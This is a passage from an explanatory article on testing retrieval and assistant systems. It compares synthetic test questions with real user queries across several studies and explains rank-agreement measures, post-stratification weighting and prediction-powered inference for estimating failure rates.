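| Embeddings (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings and keywords (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

Hit@5 was 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions than on the generated ones. It fell in six of the seven largest categories that both sets shared, so the different mix of topics can't explain the whole drop. Class schedules were the exception, because a broad keyword easily matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

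The generated set was much larger, so Kucia and Gawlik tested the effect of size by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions. The average divergence between a subset and the full generated set was 0.016 bits, with 95% of subsets between 0.007 and 0.031. The third search averaged a Hit@5 of 0.896 on these subsets and never fell below 0.824. Set size therefore does not explain the 0.203-bit divergence or the drop in Hit@5.

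It may explain part of the difference in sources, since the number of documents the generated questions covered kept rising until the full 1,851. But 165 generated questions already reached 93% of the categories, so generating more mostly added documents rather than new kinds of student need.

This control resamples only the generated questions, but the students' questions also vary by chance. For 322 independent questions in 18 categories, the formula above gives about 0.01 bits for this variation. Even if each student had asked about only one topic, leaving 89 independent answers, the figure would be about 0.03 bits. The difference in topics is too large for chance to explain.

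A program that always returned the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would score 0.545 on the students' questions, as high as the best of the three searches. On the generated questions it would score 0.233. The comparison slightly favors this program because its five pages were chosen using the same questions it is tested on. Still, it shows that a Hit@5 of 0.545 is a poor result when a few pages answer most questions. The support company should calculate this score for its own help pages before judging its search.

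The version with keyword matching scored highest on the generated questions, so a developer who had only those would have chosen it. But it brought no visible gain on the students' questions, and it takes 1.7 times as long as embeddings alone in the same software and eight times as long as the fastest version. Kucia and Gawlik attribute the difference in gain to BM25, the keyword-matching method, which has plenty of words to match in a long generated question but very few in a student's question like "Timetable?".

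The evidence is weak for their other claim, that the ranking of the searches reverses on real questions. Scores of 0.527 and 0.545 correspond to 87 and 90 questions out of 165. A difference of three questions could easily be chance, and the sample is too small to rule out a gain of a few points from keyword matching. Their explanation also doesn't always hold. On the Danish encyclopedia's short real queries, adding BM25 raised the share for which the search found any documents from 62.6% to 72.2%.

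### Limits of the study and its checklist

Kucia and Gawlik collected questions through a survey rather than from logs, and suggest that tired respondents may have written less than they would to a chatbot. Other evidence suggests that people write more in a study than in real use. When Ventirozos and colleagues asked people to write car searches from a description of a buyer, the searches averaged 15.0 words. People who made up their own searches averaged 9.5 words, and users of the live site averaged 4.8. It is therefore hard to say whether MiNIonek's eventual users will write more or less than 6.8 words.

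Surveys can still be useful for comparing generators. Ventirozos and colleagues ranked nine sets of generated queries by their distance from real ones. The ranking was almost the same whether they measured distance from live queries or from queries people had made up freely (a Kendall's tau of 0.94). When they used queries people had written from descriptions, agreement with the live ranking fell to 0.50. The Warsaw students wrote about their own needs, which is closer to making up queries freely than to writing them from descriptions.

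The 322 questions came from only 89 people, so they are not independent, but the published significance tests assume they are. Removing duplicates probably made student demand look less concentrated than it was. The study generated its synthetic questions with one tool at its default settings. A developer who specified short questions and realistic topic shares might have produced a much closer match, so the figure of 0.203 bits applies to that tool and those settings, not to synthetic questions in general.

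Kucia and Gawlik recommend five steps before releasing a system that answers from documents:

1. Generate questions to check that the search works across the whole collection.
2. Collect 50 to 100 real questions from intended users or people who know them well.
3. Compare the two sets by topic, length, sources and answerability.
4. Choose the search method with the real questions in mind, and weigh any gain against the extra waiting time.
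5. Set rules for when the system should decline or pass the user to a person.

These steps take little effort, and 50 real questions would have been enough to show that the Warsaw students wrote short questions and that many of those questions had no static source. The sample is too small for the fourth step if the developer relies on Hit@5. If half of 100 real questions have no source, only 50 remain, and a score of 0.53 on those has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. That is enough to detect a 30-point drop but not to distinguish three search methods whose scores are within two points of each other.

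## Whether synthetic and real questions pick the same system

A company choosing between two assistants needs an accurate ranking more than accurate scores. Synthetic questions change the ranking only when they help one system more than the other. Kucia and Gawlik may have seen this in Warsaw, where adding keyword matching to the search improved results on generated questions but not on students' own questions.

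### Measuring rank agreement

Search researchers often judge synthetic queries by ranking a set of search systems on real queries, ranking the same systems on synthetic ones, and comparing the two orders. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026), which imitates the queries people write about things they half remember, explains that a good stand-in for real queries should put the systems in a similar order.

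The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems. If the two rankings agree on which system is better in C pairs and disagree in D pairs, and there are no ties, then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Four systems form six pairs, so if one pair is swapped, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The share of swapped pairs is (1 − tau) / 2, so the tau of 0.82 that Rahmani and colleagues found for 31 search systems means about 43 of the 465 pairs changed order.

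*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) applies a threshold from the search researcher Voorhees, who treats two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9. With fewer than seven systems, only an identical order meets that standard. A high tau is also weak evidence of agreement when there are few systems, because a random ranking of four systems has a one in six chance of differing from another by at most one swapped pair.

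Tau also gives every pair of systems the same weight. Swapping the two best systems changes which one the company buys, but it lowers tau only as much as swapping the two worst.

### A reversal on the support assistant

Suppose the support company is considering a rival product that answers 84% of billing questions, 70% of refund questions and 60% of account questions correctly:

| Theme | Share of real traffic | Share of test | Current assistant | Rival | Rival's lead, points |
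|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 60% | 33.3% | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| Refunds | 30% | 33.3% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Account access | 10% | 33.3% | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Score on the test | | | 66.7% | 71.3% | +4.7 |
| Score on real traffic | | | 79.0% | 77.4% | −1.6 |

The rival wins on the test and loses on real traffic, although every percentage within the themes is correct. Its overall lead is the sum of each theme's share times its lead there. Refunds cancel out, so the rival comes out ahead whenever

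20 × share of account questions > 6 × share of billing questions.

The current assistant falls behind once there are more than three account questions for every ten billing questions. The test has equal numbers of each, while real traffic has fewer than two account questions for every ten billing questions. If refunds stay at 30% of traffic, the order changes when account questions reach about 16%. The company therefore doesn't need exact shares to choose correctly, because weighting the themes by even a rough estimate of traffic would put the current assistant back in front.

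A larger test with the same equal shares would make the company confident in the wrong choice. With 300 questions, the rival leads by 214 correct answers to 200, which could easily be chance, so a careful company would hesitate. At the same rates on 3,000 questions, the lead would be far too large for chance to explain.

An assistant that does at least as well as another in every theme, and better in one, wins whatever the mix of themes. The company should therefore look at the results for each theme before the total. This only protects against a wrong mix, however. The generated questions within a theme can also suit one system better than another, and the company needs real questions to find that out.

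### Four embedding models at Weights & Biases

*Generative Benchmarking*, by Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, tests whether generated questions rank embedding models the same way real questions do. Chroma, which sells retrieval software, worked on the study with Weights & Biases, using the documents and logs of WandBot, the Weights & Biases support bot.

They first removed documents that nobody would ask about, such as a news item on a startup that had raised $3 million. People labeled 250 documents as suitable or unsuitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether each document was relevant to users, complete, and something a person seeking help would want. To be kept, a document had to meet two of the three criteria. Five rounds of changes to the criteria raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 46% to 75%. The filter reduced the collection from 13,319 documents to 8,490, and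 Claude wrote one question for each remaining document. Its instructions described the product and included real queries as examples.

The comparison with real queries took much more manual work. The researchers reviewed 693 of the 2,003 distinct queries in the logs. For each one, they checked the ten documents that each embedding model had found, and searched the documentation themselves if none was relevant. They found a matching document for 560 queries, including 76 for which no model had found one. They gave more weight to queries from larger clusters so that common topics had more influence on the scores.

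The table shows two measures. Recall@10 works like Hit@5 but counts the first ten results. NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also gives more credit the higher the matching document appears:

| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | NDCG@10, real | NDCG@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
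| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |

Generated and real questions rank the models in the same order by Recall@10, giving a tau of 1. For NDCG@10 the last two models swap places, which lowers tau to 0.67. Hong and colleagues play down the swap because the two scores are close. That is true on the generated questions, where they are 0.389 and 0.397, but on real queries jina-embeddings-v3 leads by almost six points. On both measures, the generated questions failed to show a clear difference between those two models.

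The best model is the same in every column, so a company that chose a model using the generated questions would have picked the right one. If it had relied on a public benchmark, it could have got second place wrong. jina-embeddings-v3 beats text-embedding-3-large on every English task in MTEB, a widely used collection of tests for embedding models, but it does worse on WandBot's documents with both real and generated questions.

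The researchers also generated questions without the product description or the examples. The models ranked similarly on these naive questions and the real ones, but their scores were further above the real scores. Including the description and examples therefore mainly brought the scores closer to the real ones. Even then, only Recall@10 matched well, at 4 points too high on average, while NDCG@10 was 9 points too high.

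A separate experiment on nine public datasets gave similar results. When the researchers first asked Claude for questions about English Wikipedia passages, about 12% were identical or almost identical to the published test questions, which it had probably seen in training, so they showed it each published question and told it to write a different one. The new questions mostly ranked the embedding models as the published ones did. In Portuguese, the top two models swapped places when scored on the first three results, but their scores differed by less than one point on both sets of questions.

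The real-world evidence comes from one product and four models. Chroma also has a commercial interest in showing that customers can build useful tests from their own documents. The comparison leaves out the 133 real queries that had no matching document, nearly a fifth of those examined, so it can't show which embedding model would do best at returning nothing when no document matches.

### A costly choice at the Danish encyclopedia

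In the Danish encyclopedia study, synthetic questions favored the wrong system. Hussain and Nielbo compared 1,000 real queries with three synthetic sets of the same size. The first set was GPT-5.2's original output, which was wordy even though the instructions included real queries as style examples. For the other two sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question, once as keywords and once as a natural question.

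The decision was how often the encyclopedia's search should use a language model. One option was to have the model draft a hypothetical answer for every query. The other was a cascade that starts with a keyword and embedding search, which takes little compute. If that search finds nothing, a model adds related terms to the query, and it drafts an answer only if the expanded query also fails.

Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table also shows how often a search with a model's help was the best option, counting only queries for which the best and worst of five search methods differed by at least 1.5 points:

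| Questions | Mean words | Best served with a model's help | Score, cascade | Score, always drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7.0 | 52% | 4.08 | 3.94 |
| Synthetic, original output | 21.5 | 78% | 4.56 | 4.61 |
| Synthetic, keywords | 6.5 | 72% | 4.47 | 4.61 |
| Synthetic, natural questions | 14.4 | 63% | 4.62 | 4.61 |

On real queries, the cascade gave better answers than drafting every time and took an average of 66 seconds instead of 96. A developer who tested only on the original output or the keyword version would have seen drafting win and might have chosen the slower, worse system. On the natural questions, the two looked equally good, which would still have favored the cascade because it was faster.

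Drafting had its largest lead on the keyword questions, although they were about as short as real queries. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to vocabulary. Users name a topic that appears word for word in an article, while generated questions use more varied words that the article may not contain. This makes keyword search appear weaker than it is.

Drafting can also do harm when a search without a draft already finds articles. Of the 722 real queries where this happened, the two methods tied on 60%. The search without a draft did better on 21%, by 2.0 points on average, and drafting did better on 19%, by 1.3 points. A draft can lead the search away from the right article to one on a related subject.

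Drafting beat a plain embedding search on all four sets, by 0.9 points on real queries and by 0.7 to 1.6 on synthetic ones. The synthetic sets therefore led to the right choice when the difference was larger, but they did not for the closer and more practical question of whether to use drafting every time. The result comes from one reference work where most users look up facts, and it may not apply to a support assistant whose customers describe problems at length.

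### What 82 search queries can show

Two studies used the same small collection to test whether synthetic queries favor systems built on the model that wrote them. The collection contains 51 real queries, 18 written by GPT-4, and 13 written by a version of T5, a smaller model. In 2024, Rahmani and colleagues found little or no such bias. A year later, a team that included four of the same researchers concluded in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* that GPT-4 queries and GPT-4 judgments did favor systems based on GPT-4.

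The later study also estimates the size of the effect. On one measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1, using GPT-4 as the judge raised scores by about 0.07, and GPT-based systems gained a further 0.03. On NDCG, another measure of search quality, scores rose by about 0.21 in general, and the extra 0.02 for GPT-based systems could be due to chance. Most of the distortion therefore affects every system. The study describes agreement between the rankings as moderate to high and concludes that bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons.

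That seems a fair reading, but the evidence is thin. If the gap between two systems varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average gap has a margin of error of about 0.12 over 18 queries and about 0.07 over 51. A bias of 0.03 could therefore decide the order of two close systems and be too small to detect. The statistical model draws on 5,740 scores, but these all come from the same 82 queries, so its results are probably less certain than they look. Neither study reports how well rankings from two halves of the real queries agree, which would show how much of the disagreement between rankings is chance.

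The synthetic queries were also unusually good. Professional assessors kept only 31 of the 97 that the models wrote, removing those that seemed unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant documents. A company that doesn't filter its synthetic queries can't expect the same agreement with real ones.

### Formal reports and real requests for code

Most tests of coding agents have a related problem. The best known, SWE-bench, gives an agent a problem report from a public software project and runs tests on the agent's fix. People wrote these reports, but for other developers rather than for agents. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared the reports with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the requests, the developer only stated the problem, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the reports in two versions of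 SWE-bench.

The researchers took 381 SWE-bench tasks and had GPT-5.4 sort each report into parts, such as the problem, the desired behavior and the steps to reproduce it. They kept only the parts that real requests usually contain, in a casual style. The code and the tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted every task three times with each version:

| Model | Solved, original report | Solved, realistic request | Rank |
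|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 1st, still 1st |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 2nd to 3rd |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 3rd to 4th |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 4th to 2nd |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 5th, still 5th |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 6th, still 6th |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 7th, still 7th |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average, but only two of the 21 pairs changed order, which gives a tau of 0.81. Kim, Gwon and colleagues emphasize that MiMo V2.5 Pro overtook Qwen3.7 Plus. They report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between the two, but the shift calculated from the solve rates in the table is 1.5 points. The final gap of half a point is smaller than the variation between runs. The finding is still useful to a buyer, because MiMo V2.5 Pro costs 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus costs 16.1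 cents.

In further trials on four of the models, rewriting a full bug report in a casual style made no difference on average, but removing the description of the desired behavior lowered the solve rate by 8 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the user's computer had little effect. Some of the drop may be unfair to the agents, since a test can check for behavior that the shortened request no longer mentions. For a support company that wants realistic questions, what customers leave out likewise deserves more attention than their spelling.

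An earlier project, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also rewrote formal reports to resemble developers' messages. Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of each report at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the results.

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that Meta built from its developers' unedited messages to a coding assistant. The software looks for conversations that led to a single accepted change, undoes that change in the current code, and gives the original message to a new agent. Existing tests that fail without the change and pass with it are then used to check the agent's work. Language models remove messages whose results no test could check, as well as tests unrelated to the change.

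Tens of thousands of changes yielded only 132 tasks, of which five models each solved between 42.9% and 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of each other, and two smaller Claude models were clearly behind. Jha and colleagues sensibly claim only that the test separates these two groups. They don't compare their ranking of the models with a public benchmark's, so the study can't show whether formal reports would have led Meta to a different model.

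A test built from real messages may not be representative either. This one leaves out multi-turn conversations, requests for explanations, and work that developers never accepted. The last group probably includes many requests that the old assistant failed on.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, did compare rankings with one from real use. They replayed 58 recorded coding sessions with five models, using a simulated user that pursued the original developer's goals. They then compared several rankings with that of Agent Arena, which is based on real users' sessions:

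| Test | User | Tau with Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | Simulated from the developer's goals | 0.80 |
| SWE-Together | Simulated from the developer's recorded messages | 0.60 |
| DeepSWE | None | 0.53 |

The results favor realistic users, but five models form only ten pairs, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 comes from the order of a single pair. A random ranking would score at least 0.80 about 4% of the time and at least 0.60 about 12% of the time.

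The winner also depended on how detailed the developer's opening request was. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 26 tasks with a detailed request, but Claude Opus 5.5 did on the 32 with a brief one. Each model attempted each task only once, so these rankings are uncertain. If they hold up, a generator that always writes detailed requests would lead developers who write brief ones to choose the wrong model, just as too many account questions lead the support company to choose the rival.

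### When the order held

Rankings held most reliably when the systems' scores were far apart. In the RealSWE comparison, all 15 pairs of models that differed by more than three points on the original reports kept their order, while two of the six closer pairs swapped. The two embedding models that swapped on WandBot's documents were also the closest pair on the generated questions. Even without real questions, a company can treat systems with similar test scores as tied and choose between them on cost or speed.

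However, even a clear lead on synthetic questions can reverse on real ones. Drafting led by 0.14 points on the encyclopedia's 1,000 keyword questions, but the cascade led by the same amount on real queries. The two systems differed in how much they relied on users' exact words, and wording was the least realistic part of the generated questions.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* provides more evidence that agreement depends on how the systems differ. It uses four datasets, each with about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions. In two of them, the human-written questions came from real users of the software company Pega. One experiment kept the same language model and varied the search, for example by fetching one, five or ten passages. The rankings on human-written and generated questions mostly agreed, with an average tau of 0.84 when answers were scored by word overlap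 with a reference answer and 0.67 when they were scored by similarity of meaning.

The other experiment kept the search fixed and compared five language models. Here the rankings from synthetic and real questions often disagreed, and some values of tau were negative. The study suggests that different models write in different styles, which makes their scores more sensitive to how a question is phrased. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had also written the synthetic questions. With only four or five systems in each experiment, the individual values are rough, but the contrast between the two experiments appeared across datasets and measures.

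Even in the search experiment, average agreement fell to 0.08 when the score measured whether the most relevant passages came first. The top passage was usually enough to answer the generated questions, so every setting did well on them, and they couldn't show which systems were better at handling questions that need more than one passage. On most of the human-written sets, a system that fetched only one passage did clearly worse.

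The answer key also has to be sound. The rankings that Rahmani and colleagues compared barely agreed once only the source passage counted as correct.

The support company can therefore probably rely on its generated questions to test whether fetching five help pages works better than fetching one, provided some of the questions need more than one page. It should be more cautious about using them to choose between language models from different companies or to decide whether to add keyword search. For those choices, it needs to check whether the same system performs best on questions its customers typed.

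## Correcting the mix and adding a small real sample

The company can often correct a wrong mix of themes without writing any new questions. It scores each theme separately, then weights each score by the theme's share of real traffic. Statisticians call this post-stratification. If W is a theme's share of traffic and p is the share of its test questions that the assistant answers correctly, then

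estimated score = the sum over all themes of W × p.

### One set of results, three weightings

| Theme | Correct on the test | Equal weights | Complaint weights | Traffic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 90% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 60% |
| Refunds | 70% | 33.3% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Account access | 40% | 33.3% | 50% | 10% |
| Weighted score | | 66.7% | 57.5% | 79.0% |

The assistant's answers are the same in all three columns. The complaint weights give the lowest score because locked-out customers are the most likely to complain. Only the traffic weights give the assistant's true score of 79%.

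The traffic weights depend on what each conversation was about, not on whether the answer was right, so software can sort all 10,000 conversations. Someone should check some of the software's labels, since misfiled conversations distort the weights. If the company instead estimates the weights from its random sample of 200, that adds about 2 points of uncertainty to the score.

The groups can also be based on difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test prompts in different writing styles, but some rewrites fail, and the failure rate varies with the prompt's difficulty, so the remaining set may contain too many easy prompts. To correct this, the method sorts the original prompts into ten groups by how well several models answered them, then weights each group by its share of the original set.

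### When the generated questions are easier

Post-stratification assumes that the generated questions within each theme are as hard as the real ones. Suppose they are easier:

| Theme | Correct on real questions | Correct on generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 90% | 95% |
| Refunds | 70% | 85% |
| Account access | 40% | 60% |
| Score with equal weights | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Score with traffic weights | 79.0% | 88.5% |

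With traffic weights, the generated questions overstate the score by 9.5 points. With equal weights they give 80%, which is almost right, but only because the surplus of account questions happens to offset the easier wording. A company that corrected only the mix would therefore get a less accurate estimate.

This assumption often fails, as it did for most of the large categories in the Warsaw study. The size of the gap can also depend on the system. Hong and colleagues measured how often five embedding models ranked the right English Wikipedia passage first. The weakest model scored 5.8 points higher on generated questions than on the published ones, while text-embedding-3-large scored only 0.8 points higher.

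An example from speech recognition is more extreme. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a model trained on synthetic children's speech got 2.1% of words wrong on a synthetic test and 16.4% on recordings of real children. A model trained on real recordings got 4.4% wrong on the synthetic test and 8.8% on the real one. A developer with only the synthetic test would have chosen the model that makes almost twice as many mistakes with real children. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every synthetic score wouldn't have changed the models' ranking.

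Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) state the assumption mathematically in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*. They divide the data into regions and take the average difference in error between a real item and a synthetic one from the same region. The weighted sum of these differences is roughly the limit on how far the true error can be above or below the synthetic error. With pass-or-fail grading and regions as broad as the company's three themes, that limit would be 28 points even for a perfect generator, because every theme contains both right and wrong answers. The limit is useful only for much smaller regions. The researchers center each region on one real example, and they tested their method on simulated and tabular data, not on questions to a chatbot.

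### Missing themes and large weights

Post-stratification can't correct for a theme that the test leaves out, since there is no score to weight. If the company's test had no account questions, the other two themes would give (0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%) / 0.9 = 83.3%, which describes only 90% of the traffic. The assistant could get anywhere from none to all of the account questions right, so the company would know only that the overall score is between 75% and 85%.

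A theme with very few questions causes a milder version of the same problem, because each question then carries a large weight. The effective sample size shows the cost. For questions with weights w, it is

(the sum of w)² / the sum of w².

With 100 questions per theme, the weights are 1.8 for billing, 0.9 for refunds and 0.3 for account access, and the 300 questions are about as precise as 217 equally weighted ones. If the company had instead written 240 questions in the same proportions as its complaints, the 30 billing questions would each need a weight of 4.8, and the whole set would be only as precise as 76 equally weighted ones. The formula is rough because it ignores how much the answers vary within each theme. A direct calculation gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points for the first set and 7.1 for the second.

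*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies this check to panels of simulated consumers. A classifier estimates the probability e that a profile is synthetic, and each synthetic profile gets the weight (1 − e) / e, so profiles that resemble real customers count more. By the paper's thresholds, the overlap is adequate if the effective sample size is more than 10% of the panel. Below 10%, results may be unstable, and below 1%, the panel doesn't cover the company's customers.

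A company could weight questions by length in the same way, but only if the generator has produced some questions of each length found in real use. In the Airbnb comparison, 34.9% of real queries had one or two words, compared with 3.9% of CASTLE's. Weighting CASTLE's queries to match would reduce the effective sample size to about 28% of the actual number of queries. The adapted InPars method produced no queries that short, so weighting could not correct its set.

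### What 100 real questions add

Real questions can show whether the generated ones are too easy. Suppose the company draws 100 refund questions at random from its traffic, each from a different customer, and a person finds that the assistant answered 70 correctly. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.09,

so the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. That is too imprecise to track small improvements, but it is enough to show that the 85% from the generated questions is too high. Detecting smaller gaps takes many more questions, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

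A sample without any failures also doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the assistant failed on a share f of questions, the probability of seeing no failures in 100 questions would be (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when f is about 3%, so a perfect result on 100 questions is still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. In general, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect result, by the same 5% threshold, is about 3 divided by the number of questions. To show that a fault occurs less than once in 2,000 questions, the company would need about 6,000 questions without a failure.

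*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company whose internal language model platform gets about 100,000 queries a month, many of them filled-in templates. Random sampling kept the proportions right but included many near-copies. Methods that selected for variety counted filled-in templates as different requests and distorted each service's share. The company therefore compared sampling methods on both variety and closeness to the full traffic, with closeness measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance for prompt length, task type and two other properties. The support company could more simply sample at random, merge near-copies and weight each merged question by its number of copies.

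### Prediction-powered inference

People can label only a few conversations, but a grader can score all of them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. The labeled sample shows how far the grader's average is off, and the method corrects the grader's average on the full traffic by that amount:

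estimate = grader's rate on all traffic + (human rate − grader's rate) on the labeled sample.

In the support company's 200 labeled conversations, people judged 42 answers wrong (21%). Suppose the grader flags 27 of those 42 and 8 of the other 158, for a total of 35 (17.5%), and flags 16.6% of all 10,000 conversations. The estimated failure rate is then 16.6% + (21% − 17.5%) = 20.1%, close to the 21% that people found in the sample.

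With n labeled and N graded conversations, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(D/n + G/N),

where D is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the human one, and G is the variance of the grader's verdicts. This gives 4.7 points, compared with 5.6 for the human labels alone. The company would need about 285 labels to get the same precision without the grader. On the same data, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a margin of 7 points, which is worse than not using the grader at all. It divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is only 0.59 for this grader, while PPI simply adds a difference.

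*PPI++* (2023) adds a setting, λ, that determines how much the grader counts. At 0 the grader has no effect, and at 1 the method is ordinary PPI. The software sets λ to make the margin as narrow as possible. Here λ is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 20.4% with a margin of 4.4 points.

The number of labels that PPI saves varies widely. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labeled images with PPI and 449 without it. For a question about income and health insurance, they needed 5,569 records with PPI and 6,653 without it. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, used the method to estimate the accuracy of five image classifiers and found that it made the estimates as precise as about 50% more labels would have. However, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the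 gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice.

Most of this variation comes from differences in how closely the grader's verdicts match the human ones. If the two have a correlation of r and there are plenty of graded conversations, PPI++ gives the precision of about 1 / (1 − r²) times as many human labels. The example grader has a correlation of 0.63, so 200 labels give about the same precision as 330 would without it. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain would be only 10%.

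Estimates from very small samples are harder to improve. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation is above 1 / √(n − 2), which would be 0.24 for the 20 labeled account conversations. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) addresses small samples by using labels from related tasks to recalibrate the grader, while still correcting each task with its own labels. The company could treat its three themes as related tasks.

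### Why generated questions can't replace the traffic

The PPI guarantee holds for any grader, however poor, but only if the labeled and graded conversations come from the same traffic. Suppose the company instead runs the grader on 10,000 generated questions that have the right mix of themes but are easier, as in the earlier example. The assistant fails on 11.5% of them, and the grader flags 11.3%. Adding the same correction of 3.5 points gives a failure rate of 14.8%, with a margin of 4.7 points. The interval ends at 19.5% and misses the true 21% because the correction accounts for the grader's mistakes but not for the easier questions, which caused most of the error.

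In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau and colleagues use machine-written labels for real inputs and assume that both sets of inputs come from the same source. The title mentions synthetic data, which could mislead a developer on this point. Angelopoulos and colleagues also have a version that handles known differences between the sets, such as a different proportion of women. It could correct a wrong mix of themes, but like post-stratification, it assumes that questions from the two sets are equally hard within each group.

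Song and colleagues describe two other ways to lose the guarantee. The first is to label only conversations that drew complaints, because the correction then applies only to those. The company can label more account conversations, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection and the calculation adjusts for those chances. The second mistake is to use the same labels to improve the grader and to correct it. The grader then looks more accurate on the labeled conversations than it is elsewhere, and the interval is too narrow. Choosing what to label next based on earlier results needs special methods, such as those in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

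### Methods that do use generated data

Recent work offers three ways to use fully synthetic examples without treating them as real.

In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) generate each synthetic text from one real text. This pairing lets their method measure whether results on the synthetic texts predict results on the real ones. If so, the estimate becomes more precise; otherwise the method falls back on the real data, at least in large samples. However, it needs a large collection of real texts in addition to the labeled ones. A company with such a collection can already run its grader on it, so the synthetic texts are useful only if they improve the estimate beyond what that grading provides.

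For a company choosing between two versions of its assistant, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, offer a safeguard. Their method concludes that the new version is better in either of two cases:

- The real questions alone show it at the usual 5% error level.
- The real and synthetic questions together show it at 5%, and the real ones alone show it at a slightly looser level, such as 7%.

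The chance of wrongly declaring the new version better then never exceeds 7%, however bad the synthetic questions are. Suppose the two versions differ on 50 real questions and the new one wins 31. If they were equally good, it would win at least 31 about 6% of the time. That is below the 7% limit, so the synthetic questions can decide the result. If it wins only 30, the probability rises to about 10%, and no number of synthetic questions can change the result. Synthetic questions can therefore change only close decisions. Bashari and colleagues tested this on language models, using 30 competition math problems as the real data and another collection of math problems as the "synthetic" data, so their trial doesn't show how much questions written by a model would help.

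Before release there may be no real questions at all. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, estimate the likely error from earlier tasks for which both real and synthetic results exist. Suppose the company has launched nine similar assistants and the largest gap between the synthetic and real scores was 12 points. If the new assistant is effectively another draw from the same group, its gap has at least a 90% chance of being no larger. A synthetic score of 88%, with a margin of 2 points, would then mean a real score of at least 74%. (The full method also allows for uncertainty in the past gaps and can shift the interval if the synthetic scores are usually too high.)

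Tan and Zrnic tested this on simulated answers to a US election survey, with 33 results from the previous survey as the earlier tasks. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were too narrow and missed the true averages, while the widened intervals contained the true averages about as often as intended. Few companies have nine comparable launches. The reasoning also fails if the new assistant is unlike the earlier ones, for example if it is the first to serve customers in another language.

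### Keeping the suite up to date

Traffic shares change, as they have for ChatGPT, so the company should recalculate them regularly and keep the old weights for comparison. If account access grew from 10% to 20% of traffic and billing fell to 50%, the score would drop from 79% to 74% even though the assistant hadn't changed. Reporting the new results with both sets of weights shows how much of a change in the score comes from the assistant and how much from the traffic mix.

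*AI Evals* recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh traces per cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and after major changes such as a new model. Some of each batch should be drawn at random so that the company can keep estimating the failure rate. If the company draws 100 at random each time, the margin of error for five batches combined is less than 4 points, as long as the assistant hasn't changed between them. Once developers have used a question to fix the assistant, they should move it to the set that checks whether old faults have returned, and add a new question to the sample in its place.

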